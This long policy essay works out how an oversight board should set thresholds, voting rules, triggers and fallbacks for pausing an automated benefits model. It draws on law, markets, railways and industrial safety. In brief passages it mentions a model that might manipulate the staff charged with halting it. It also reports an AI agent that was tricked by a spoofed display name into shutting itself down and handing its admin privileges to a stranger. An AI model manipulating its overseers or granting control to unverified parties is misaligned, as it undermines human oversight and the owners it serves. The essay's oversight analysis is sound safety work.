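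The US Supreme Court set a stricter standard in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had sought limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because they believed the sonar injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts had held that plaintiffs with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court required them to show that such harm was likely. It added that even a likely injury would not have outweighed the Navy's need for realistic training.

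On this standard, a plaintiff with a 1% or 3.8% chance of being right would get no preliminary injunction, however large the harm. An oversight board has some reason to set a lower threshold, because its pause may last only a month, while an injunction can bind a party for the whole lawsuit, and because the board exists to check decisions of this kind. But the ruling is a useful warning against treating the worst outcome as the normal one. A payment stop can be wrong without doing lasting damage. If only one wrongful stop in ten costs a claimant €10,000 and the office fully repairs the harm from the others, the average H is €1,000, and the threshold for a pause with a perfect review is 9.1%.

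### Whether anyone can measure these quantities

Judge Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, objected that nobody could ever put numbers on P, Hp or Hd, and that the majority had not tried. Mullenix (1987) went further in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, arguing that the formula is useless without numbers, and that numbers would make a judge's subjective guesses look objective. Posner conceded that the factors are usually hard to measure. He presented the formula as a way to show how they relate, and denied that it created a new legal standard.

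That reply has merit because the calculation needs only a ratio. If the board thinks there is a 10% chance that a decision is wrong, a pause with a perfect review is worthwhile whenever H is more than nine times d. The board only has to agree that losing a home is more than nine times as bad as a month's overpayment, without putting a price on the home, and few members would hesitate to agree. With the flawed review, H would have to exceed roughly €3,500, which leaves more room for disagreement, but still not much.

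Unlike judges, boards can also estimate p directly by checking a sample, because a benefits model makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, while a lawsuit happens once. A board that declines to use numbers still weighs the same things, but nobody else can inspect how.

The objection still holds near the threshold, because nobody can tell by intuition whether the chance of error is 0.5% or 2%, and in the example the right answer changes between them. It is also strong for a new system with no record. But sometimes the stakes are high enough that a precise estimate is unnecessary. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the second crash, on preliminary evidence and before anyone had established the cause. China acted on 11 March 2019, Europe on the 12th and the United States on the 13th. When H is hundreds of lives, estimates of p could differ tenfold and probably still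 point to the same decision, even for the US order, which had no end date and therefore needed the evidence for a veto.

### Why most holds will be false stops

A board cannot investigate every decision by hand, so it needs a way to choose which ones to hold. Suppose the model stops 10,000 payments a year, and 2% of these stops are seriously wrong. This rate is above the threshold for a perfect review but below the 3.8% threshold for the flawed one, so holding every stop would not be worthwhile with the flawed review. Instead, the office installs a monitor, a second program that flags suspicious stops. It flags 90% of the wrong stops and 5% of the sound ones.

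| | Seriously wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and held | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| All payment stops | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 holds (27%) are justified, even though the monitor seems accurate. Sound stops outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 5% of the sound ones produces the other 490 holds. At half an hour per file, the reviews take 335 hours, about nine weeks of work for one person.

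The monitor is useful even though 73% of its holds turn out to be false alarms. The other 27% are wrong stops, compared with 3.8% of all stops and only 0.2% of those it leaves alone. The weak point is the review, because if reviewers miss half the errors, 90 of the 180 wrong stops they look at go ahead anyway. At that miss rate, forbidding every flagged stop costs less than reviewing it once more than 26.5% of flagged stops are wrong. The monitor's 27% is just past that threshold, so forbidding saves only about €20 a case. If reviewers missed a quarter of the errors instead, the average cost of a hold would fall from about €1,490 to €810, and pausing would again be clearly better than forbidding.

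The result depends on how common errors are. If the office improved the model until only 0.2% of stops were seriously wrong, the same monitor would flag 18 wrong stops and 499 sound ones. Only 3.5% of the holds would be justified. That is below the break-even point, so the office should raise the level of suspicion at which the monitor flags a stop.

### Resetting the threshold from the record

No board will know these rates at the start, and they will drift as the model and the claimants change. Somebody should therefore record what triggered each hold, how long it lasted, what the reviewer found and what happened to the claimant afterwards. The triggers and durations give a better estimate of d, and the outcomes give better estimates of p and H.

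To decide whether to move the threshold, the board should sort past holds by how suspicious the monitor rated them and check how many in the least suspicious group were justified. The overall share of justified holds can mislead, because an average of 27% could combine strong flags that are right 60% of the time with weak ones that are right 1% of the time. If fewer than 3.8% of the holds in the least suspicious group were justified, the board should stop holding such cases. If the share is well above 3.8%, the monitor is probably letting through other cases that deserve a hold.

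The log will also mislead the board if it takes the reviewers' findings at face value. Reviewers who miss half the errors and wrongly block 5% of sound stops would uphold about 115 of the 670 holds, so the log would show an error rate of 17% when the true rate is 27%. To correct for this, the board can estimate how often reviewers err by having a second person re-examine some files without seeing the first result.

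A log of holds doesn't include the stops that the monitor missed, so the office should also check a random sample of unflagged stops. If it checks 500 and finds no serious errors, a standard statistical rule of thumb lets it be about 95% confident that the serious error rate among unflagged stops is below 0.6%. This estimate is too rough to show how many errors the monitor misses, but it is enough to show that holding the unflagged stops would not be worthwhile.

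The board should expect a good threshold to produce many pauses that turn out to be unnecessary. If it pauses whenever p reaches 10%, about nine in ten of the pauses called at exactly 10% will be unnecessary in hindsight, but they will still have been worth calling. Reviewing the threshold on fixed dates makes the board less likely to raise it after one embarrassing false stop or lower it after one scandal.

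### Automatic triggers and the stock market

A board can also have a pause start automatically when a measurement reaches a set level. Such a trigger makes sense only if the chance of error is usually above the break-even point when the pause starts. Stock exchanges have the longest public experience with the difficulty of setting such triggers. Their market-wide circuit breakers halt all trading when prices move by a set amount, to give traders time to take in information.

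US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index fell by 508 points, or 22.6%, in one day. They first tripped in October 1997, when the index fell by 554 points. IEX, a US stock exchange, reports in *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* that the consensus was that this halt was "needless at best". The trigger levels were set in points, and the index had more than tripled since 1987, so a fall of 554 points was only 7.2%. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, the triggers are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close in the S&P 500, a broader index. A benefits office that pauses its model after it stops 1,000 payments in a month would have the same problem as its caseload grew, and should use a share of claims instead.

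China introduced its own circuit breaker at the start of 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, a 5% move in the main index stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. The index hit both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. The regulator's spokesman denied the breaker was the main reason for the slump but said its negative effects had outweighed the positive ones, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts thought the two levels were too low and too close together. After the first halt, prices had to fall only another two percentage points to end the day's trading, whereas the first two US levels are six points apart.

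The trigger may also have changed the behaviour it was meant to measure. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it locks them in, and their selling makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply as prices approach the trigger, and found support for this "magnet effect" in market data. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concludes that the two January halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment to new information.

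Evidence from the US conflicts with this. US circuit breakers tripped four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' industry body, found that prices generally steadied after these halts and that traders held back just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. The WFE is not neutral, since its members run circuit breakers. But its finding and the earlier one may both be right, because a 5% threshold with a second close behind gives traders more reason to rush than a 7% threshold with the next one far away.

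A magnet effect occurs only when people can see the trigger coming and gain by acting first. Claimants would rarely be in that position, but the people who run the model might be. If they knew that 1,000 stops in a month would pause it, they could keep the count at 999 by holding some back until the next month. If the trigger were a number of appeals, a campaign group could set it off by filing them in bulk. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that the magnet effect weakens when the trigger is a level of volatility instead of a price. By analogy, a benefits office might avoid these problems by using a measure that staff and campaigners cannot easily manipulate, such as the error rate in a random sample of files.

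Small changes to a trigger can also have large effects. In the sonar case, the Navy already shut off its sonar when a marine mammal came within 200 yards of a ship, and the disputed order extended this to 2,200 yards. This elevenfold increase in distance made the area in which a sighting would force a shutdown 121 times as large, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the Navy could lose several days of training with each extra shutdown. Under its own rule, the Navy also reduced sonar power at 1,000 yards and again at 500 before shutting it off. A benefits office could copy this staged approach by having a person check a sample of stops at the first warning level, holding the suspicious ones at the next, and pausing the whole model only at the last.

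Exchanges also have a procedure for learning from each halt. After the four halts in March 2020, a senior SEC official asked the exchanges to study them, and the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) followed about a year after the halts. Rules that the exchanges filed with the SEC in 2022 require an analysis and recommendations after every market-wide halt. A benefits board that adopts a numerical trigger could require the same, but it should allow less than a year for the report, because by then the trigger may have prevented, or failed to prevent, thousands more payment cutoffs.

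## Choosing who may call a pause and how many must agree

Once a nine-member board has decided how sure it must be before pausing an automated decision, it has to choose how many members must agree. That number acts as an evidence threshold, because a decision to stop a payment is more likely to be wrong if it worries six members than if it worries one. Requiring fewer votes means the board will pause more correct decisions but miss fewer wrong ones. The best number for a pause is usually well below a majority. It is lower still if members are reluctant to speak up, and the record of other emergency stops suggests that many will be.

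### What each extra vote changes

Suppose that each of the nine members, judging independently, recognises a harmful payment stop 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound one 10% of the time. One in ten of the payment stops before the board is harmful. As before, letting a harmful stop go ahead costs €10,000, holding a sound one for a month costs €100, and the review is always correct. The binomial distribution gives these results.

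| Votes needed | Harmful cases paused | Sound cases paused | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 61% | €55 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 23% | €24 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 5.3% | €30 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.8% | €100 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.09% | €267 |
| 6 | 48% | under 0.01% | €517 |

A one-vote rule misses almost no harmful cases but halts three in five sound ones. A five-vote majority rule almost never halts a sound case but misses more than a quarter of the harmful ones. Since a miss costs a hundred times as much as a false stop, the majority rule is more expensive than pausing every case without a vote, which would cost €90.

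Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives a formula for the best number of votes in a committee that accepts or rejects investment projects. It also works for the board if the "project" is a pause. The best number is the smallest whole number above

(ln β − n ln r) / ln(t / r)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the other terms are as follows.

- n is the number of members, here nine.
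- t is how many times likelier a member is to vote for a pause when the case is harmful than when it is sound. Here it is 60%/10%, or 6.
- r is the same ratio for votes against a pause, 40%/90%, or about 0.44.
- β compares the stakes before anyone votes. Pausing every sound case would cost 0.9 × €100, and missing every harmful one would cost 0.1 × €10,000, so β is 90/1,000, or 0.09.

The formula gives 1.88, so the board should require two votes. Each member who votes for a pause instead of against it multiplies the estimated odds of harm by t/r, or 13.5. If exactly one member votes for a pause, the eight votes against lower the estimated chance of harm from 10% to 0.1%. If exactly two do, the chance is 1.4%, just above the 1.0% at which a pause with a perfect review breaks even.

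With the flawed review from the earlier example, in which reviewers miss half the errors, the formula gives three votes for a pause. For a veto by a board that cannot pause, it gives four. A board that doesn't know how good its reviewers are could reasonably require three votes for a pause. Compared with requiring two, this costs €6 more per case if the review is perfect and about €20 less if it is flawed.

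According to Sah, majority voting is the best rule when members are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one, and when the gains and losses from accepting every project cancel out. The benefits board meets neither condition. Its members miss harmful cases four times as often as they object to sound ones, and the gains and losses are unequal.

Absences make the majority rule worse. If three members are away and the rules still require five votes, the remaining six pause only 23% of harmful cases, compared with 82% under a three-vote rule.

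### Members who make the same mistakes

These figures assume, as Sah's formula does, that members err independently. But members of a real board may all read the same monthly report from the benefits office. If none of them has ever been paid every four weeks, they may all miss that the model treats a month with two paydays as a pay rise.

Suppose the nine members all share one view, right or wrong, in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. Each member is just as accurate as before.

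| Votes needed | Harmful cases paused, independent | Harmful cases paused, partly shared views | Sound cases paused, independent | Sound cases paused, partly shared views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 80% | 61% | 36% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 79% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 73% | 67% | 0.09% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 48% | 54% | under 0.01% | 5.0% |

The low thresholds now miss far more faults, because when all nine members overlook one, nobody votes for a pause. Under the majority rule, false stops rise from about one sound case in 1,100 to one in 20. Under the two-vote rule, the average loss rises from €24 to about €217. If the review really were perfect, the board would do better to skip the vote and send every case to the reviewer.

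Adding more members who read the same report would hardly help. Even on a board of 100 such members, a one-vote rule would catch only 80% of harmful cases. Adding one caseworker or debt adviser, who sees different evidence, would probably help more than adding several members who don't.

The order in which members talk and vote also matters. Sah warns that when people communicate, one person's errors can contaminate another's information. In its 2025 analysis, the EDPS describes a partial remedy: two people assess a case at the same time without seeing each other's conclusions. A board could do the same by collecting written votes before any discussion.

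The figure of one half is invented, but a board can estimate its own by giving its members old cases that it knows were harmful and comparing their answers. Two independent members would agree on about 52% of the cases, while two who share views half the time would agree on 76%. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a 2026 self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends recording how often overseers agree.

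### Either of two people, or one after the other

Nine people cannot read every doubtful file, so case-level holds usually depend on one or two caseworkers. With two caseworkers, either can be allowed to place a hold alone, or both can be required to agree. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) calls the first arrangement a polyarchy and the second a hierarchy. In a polyarchy, each person can approve a project alone, while in a hierarchy the first person's approval only sends it up to the second.

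If two caseworkers are as accurate as the board members above and either can hold a payment stop, they catch 84% of harmful cases and hold 19% of sound ones. If the second must approve the first one's request, they catch 36% and hold 1%. Requiring a third person's approval would lower the share of harmful cases caught to about 22%. An office that requires a team leader and then a manager to approve each hold is therefore mostly increasing the number of harmful cases it misses, though it may think it is being careful.

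These figures assume that people apply the same standard under both arrangements, but Sah notes that someone whose approval is final should ask for stronger evidence than someone whose approval faces another check. A caseworker who can hold a payment stop alone should be somewhat surer than one who can only ask for a hold, which narrows the gap between the two arrangements.

Sah also suspects that hierarchies are especially bad at recognising unfamiliar ideas, since each layer may reject what it has never seen before. A new kind of software fault could be dismissed in the same way. Perez reports that in 2014, operators at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed several control-room alarms to a long-standing problem with condensation in the pipes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

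### Stops that nobody uses

A rule that lets any one person call a pause works only if someone is willing to call it. On 27 February 2026, shortly before five in the morning, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

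Anyone present could have pressed the stop button without permission or expertise, and the danger was visible. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. One incident before the campaign and one after cannot prove that it worked, but reminding people that they have a power costs very little.

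Pilots do have training and a clear duty to act, yet they also tend to continue unstable approaches. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. The crew should then abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation estimate that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. One likely reason is that most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so crews learn that continuing usually works. A reviewer who sees hundreds of sound payment stops for every harmful one could learn the same lesson. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

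Members' reluctance to vote for a pause affects some voting rules much more than others. Suppose members vote for a pause in only half of the harmful cases they recognise. The one-vote rule still catches 96% of harmful cases, but the share caught falls from 97.5% to 54% under the three-vote rule and from 73% to 10% under the majority rule. A board whose members hesitate should lower the number of votes required or find out why they hesitate, and probably do both.

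### Stops that people misuse

A pause that anyone can call can also be misused. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, according to Perez. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Four a week is a nuisance for one operator, but without knowing how often passengers pulled the alarm for good reason, we can't tell whether open access was worth the delays.

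Some operators have tried to prevent misuse by not advertising the stop button. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons, fearing that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. An unadvertised power to pause a benefits model would have the same weakness, because the people who most needed it might not know it existed.

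Railways found a better compromise. On current British trains, anyone can pull the alarm. At a platform, it applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who knows more about the danger of stopping and decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

Letting people call for a pause works only if they learn that somebody has received the message. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and noticed little or no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Much the same happened at Clapham Common in 2023, when around 100 passengers left a train without waiting for staff. A caseworker who reports a fault and hears nothing may well stop reporting faults.

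Any worker on Toyota's production line who suspects a quality or safety problem can pull an "andon" cable, which stops production while staff deal with the problem (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* presents the cable as an example of an effective practice but gives no figures for how often workers pull it or how often they are right. The example shows that a large manufacturer is willing to let junior staff stop production immediately, but not what the stops cost or prevent.

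### How well people oversee algorithms

The EU's AI Act assumes that people can notice when an automated system goes wrong. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) criticises the Act for expecting overseers to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop a system, although they easily slip into approving its decisions without scrutiny.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 policies on human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. Most of the research found that people often accept wrong outputs and override right ones. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States departed from algorithmic advice, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. In Allegheny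 County, Pennsylvania, however, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

In the voting calculation, accepting wrong outputs lowers the 60%, and overriding right ones raises the 10%. If the two rates became equal, votes would carry no information about whether an output is wrong, so no voting rule could help.

In a 2025 study described by the EDPS, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, others received them from a system without that design, and the rest received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If benefits staff behave similarly, they may be slow to challenge a wrongly stopped payment when stopping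 it saves the city money.

High agreement with a system is hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it in 95% of cases. They may have deferred to it too readily, or it may usually have been right. An auditor needs cases with known answers to tell which. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a test of this kind in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

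Sometimes an organisation makes it hard for its own staff to question automated decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used income data to claim back welfare payments, many staff issued debt notices without proper review because their targets were based on volume.

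Time pressure can make a review superficial even when nobody discourages careful checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants twenty minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study had only four groups of three people, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the office could easily create similar conditions by giving one caseworker hundreds of flagged files.

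The EDPS checklist addresses several of these problems by recommending a maximum workload per shift, more than one independent overseer for decisions with serious effects on individuals, and a documented way to break ties. It also suggests planting simulated errors and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. These tests would give the benefits board measured rates to replace the assumed 60% and 10%, although staff may be more alert if they know a test is under way.

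### Letting one person start a pause and more people continue it

A board can set different rules for an hour-long pause and a month-long one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a staged rule for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk could call an immediate halt to a model's training, which a designated contact would carry out. Within the hour, the person who called the halt would have to justify it to the internal compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the question would go within several more hours to the project's board, which would have the final say on whether to resume training or extend the pause.

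The contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The benefits model is unlikely to manipulate anyone, but the same principle applies to ordinary conflicts of interest. The person who switches off the model should not report to a manager whose bonus depends on the savings the model produces.

Suppose a staged rule lets any one member hold a payment stop for a day and lets three votes extend the hold to a month. On the earlier figures, delaying a sound stop by a day costs about €3.30. Single members would hold 61% of sound stops, but this would add less than €2 to the average loss per case. If the board can meet within that day, the first stage is worth its cost as long as at least one in 500 harmful stops would otherwise do its damage before the meeting. This seems likely because rent falls due on a particular day.

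If nobody learns anything during the first day, the members vote on the same evidence as before and catch no more harmful cases than the three-vote rule would have caught alone. If somebody reads the file and each member's chance of recognising harm rises from 60% to 80%, the three-vote rule catches more than 99.9% of the harmful cases that reach the second stage.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the first stage and suggests that senior approval for pauses longer than an hour would limit the damage. She also considers letting staff only request a pause, with the compliance or risk team required to review each request quickly. This option protects better against sabotage but is slower, and whether the delay is acceptable depends on how fast the harm could happen.

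After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California adopted a rule for oil refineries that is closer to a right to request a pause. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The restriction makes sense because an abrupt shutdown can release dangerous material. A benefits model is much easier to stop safely, provided that claimants keep receiving money in the meantime, so its caseworkers could be allowed to order a pause themselves. Whether claimants should also be able to trigger a pause is a separate question, because they know their own circumstances but cannot see how the model treats everyone else.

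### Discouraging misuse without discouraging use

Penalties are the oldest safeguard. In 1933, a sign on the London Underground's alarm handles listed a £5 penalty for improper use, and activating an emergency system on London's railways without reasonable cause is still an offence. Fines probably do not deter everyone, given the 219 alarms in 2018, but nobody knows how many there would have been without fines.

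For an oversight board, the wording of the offence matters more than the size of the penalty. Under the one-vote rule above, only about 15% of pauses would turn out to be justified, so penalising every mistaken pause would punish most callers and soon discourage them from calling pauses. It would be better to penalise only pauses called "without reasonable cause", because that test depends on what the caller knew at the time.

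Penalties also require knowing who called the pause. Perez points out that when anyone present can stop an escalator, it may be impossible to trace who did. Software can log each caller's name, but the login needs to be secure. In one case Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

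If callers are named, managers can retaliate against them. In its checklist, the EDPS therefore asks for a formal mechanism that lets operators halt an entire system without risk of reprisal. Hastings-Woodhouse points to stop-work programmes in construction and manufacturing, which let employees refuse hazardous work, and to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for technical disagreements. Under that procedure, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the concern, and the employee can appeal. She also suggests having a surrogate present the case so that the person who raised it can remain anonymous. The benefits board could let an independent officer see the caller's name while the office sees only the reasons.

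A written ban on retaliation is probably not enough. The EDPS notes that staff may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that retaliation has occasionally happened even at US agencies that forbid it, and that it is untested whether whistleblower law protects people who use official dissent channels. A board could check for subtler retaliation by comparing the later appraisals and promotions of people who called pauses with those of their colleagues.

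Limits on repeat use are meant to prevent one determined member from keeping a system off indefinitely. If each of the nine members could call one thirty-day pause a year alone, together they could stop the model for 270 days. With three-day pauses, the total would be 27 days. The board therefore needs to limit solo pauses per system as well as per member. It could allow a second solo pause of the same system only on new evidence and require three votes for any other repeat pause. Pauses that a review found justified should not count toward the limit, because otherwise a member who had just caught two real faults could not call a pause alone over a third.

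## Choosing what happens while a decision is on hold

Whenever a decision is paused, a fallback takes effect. In the earlier calculations, a one-month hold cost only €100 because the city kept paying. With a different fallback, the same hold can do more harm than the decision it delays.

### Holding a stop and holding a grant

When the benefits board holds a decision to stop a payment, the simplest fallback is to leave things as they are, so the claimant keeps getting paid. When the board holds a decision to grant a payment, the same fallback leaves a new claimant without the money until somebody finishes the review.

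Suppose the model approves a new claim worth €400 a month and the board suspects a mistake. If the claim is invalid and payments begin, the city loses €2,000 before anyone notices. If the claim is valid, we assume that a month without payment causes €10,000 of lasting harm to one claimant in ten, an average cost of €1,000 per claimant. With a perfect review, holding the approval is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 1,000/3,000, or 33%, compared with 1.0% for holding a decision to stop payments.

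The office could instead pay the €400 during the review. A claimant with a valid claim then loses nothing, and an invalid claim costs the city €400 instead of €2,000. If a review costs €20, this hold is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake exceeds 1.25%. Paying during the hold is cheaper than not paying unless the board is more than about 71% sure that the claim is invalid.

The United States makes interim payments on some disability claims. According to the Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income Expedited Payments* (2026), the agency can pay an applicant for up to six months while she waits for a final decision. AARP's *What is presumptive disability?* adds that applicants typically keep the money even if the agency later denies their claims on medical grounds. But the agency makes these payments only to people it considers highly likely to qualify,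 a much stricter test than the invented figures above would require.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a planner for humanitarian aid that can place people in a queue for human review but can never reject them. It has so far been trained only on synthetic data. Unless the aid agency helps people while they wait, the wait has the same effect as a refusal for as long as it lasts.

### A British check that stopped the money first

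In August 2025, the British tax authority, HMRC, began using travel records on a large scale to find people who still claimed Child Benefit after moving abroad. It immediately suspended payments to the people it flagged, before deciding whether they were eligible, and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. By October it had opened 23,794 such enquiries, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

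HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that about 14,400 of the claimants had turned out to be entitled to the benefit and 9,300 (39%) had not. The travel records had flagged eligible people who, for example, flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border from Ireland. Of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland under enquiry, 744 were eligible.

The trigger was poor, and stopping payments as the fallback made its errors much more expensive. The average Child Benefit payment is about £160 a month (total spending divided by the number of families). At that rate, paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.5 million, even if HMRC recovered none of it. HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million. Stopping payments to all 14,400 eligible claimants would have withheld about £2.3 million a month. HMRC later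 backdated the payments, but it could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to reinstate them.

Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC suspends payment.

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025, but this did not restart payments to people already under enquiry. Marks reports that in October HMRC had confirmed only 2,500 people as eligible, and 20,800 enquiries were still open. HMRC handled these separately, partly by checking payroll records and reinstating some payments automatically. A board that pauses its benefits model will also have to decide what to do about payments the model has already stopped.

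### What engineers mean by a safe stop

Engineers who design emergency stops have to decide what condition a machine should be in afterwards. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk (ISO, 2015). IEC 60204-1, a companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, and each has a rough equivalent in the benefits office.

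| Stop category | The machine | The benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | The office disconnects the model immediately, leaving some files half processed |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then power goes off | The model takes no new files, finishes those it has started, then goes offline |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and power stays on | The model keeps scoring claims, but its scores no longer affect payments |

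Cutting the power is not always safe. *Stop Categories*, a technical explainer, notes that a vertical machine part may fall when the power goes off unless a mechanical brake holds it, and that some devices need power to stay safe. But leaving the power on also exposes people to hazards, and the standards do not permit category 2 stops, which leave it on, to be used as emergency stops.

Category 2 suits a pause for investigation, because the board can compare the model's new scores with what reviewers find. However, a forgotten connection could still carry scores to the payment system. If someone has tampered with the model, the office should disconnect it.

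Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, says an emergency stop must cover the whole machine unless stopping everything would itself cause hazards. A benefits office will often need that exception. If the model runs inside the payment system, switching off both would leave every claimant unpaid.

Trained operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order. Perez explains that a running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. If the operators miss an alarm, an automatic system closes valves when a reading crosses a limit, with relief valves and physical containment as further backups. In a common design, losing power or a signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

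Under an 1898 rule book for London's Metropolitan Railway, a driver who set off a warning charge on the track and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal. A benefits office also has to choose what a missing score means. If its payment software treats a blank as "not eligible", a server fault that leaves scores blank will stop people's payments even though no one decided to stop them.

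The protective system can also fail. In 2017, investigators found malware written to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Perez reports that they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A fallback that uses the same software and passwords as the benefits model would be open to the same fault or attack.

Sometimes the safest response is to continue briefly, as when a British train driver carries on to the next platform after an alarm. If the board calls a pause halfway through the monthly payment run, the office should probably finish the run first, as long as it can leave out the payment stops that the board doubts.

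### A train that had already stopped

A stopped system can still do harm if nobody secures it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* describes what happened after an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, on the evening of 5 July 2013.

The engineer set seven hand brakes. The rules required enough hand brakes to hold the train on their own and a test to confirm it, but the engineer ran the test with the locomotives' air brakes still on. The train didn't move, which gave the false impression that the hand brakes were enough. Investigators later calculated that the train needed between 17 and 26.

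After the engineer left, the one locomotive still running caught fire. Firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions required. This also shut down the compressor that fed the air brakes. The air leaked out too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes on the tank cars. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

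The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors, the first being that the parked train relied on a locomotive that was not in proper working order. The fallback depended on this locomotive, which any emergency crew was likely to switch off, and the test could not reveal the problem because the locomotive was running at the time.

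A benefits office could make the same mistake if it tested whether clerks can pay people without the model, but left the model's server running to supply their list of bank details. The test would succeed, but payments would fail on the first day of a real pause, when the server was off.

### Fallbacks that engineers have tested in advance

Rashid Mushkani's *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* proposes the expiring holds on power, building and traffic algorithms described earlier and gives each hold a fallback.

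The proposal begins with monitors, which are measurements that can trigger a hold. They track how unevenly harm falls on different groups, the predicted rate of hazards, how long accessible services are out of action and the quality of service. For uneven harm, the monitor is a disparity ratio,

D = (h₁/b₁) / (h₂/b₂)

where h₁ is the harm to a designated group, such as electricity it needed but did not get, b₁ is a baseline such as the electricity it needed in total, and h₂ and b₂ are the same quantities for everyone else. If people with medical needs lose 12% of the power they need and others lose 10%, D is 1.2.

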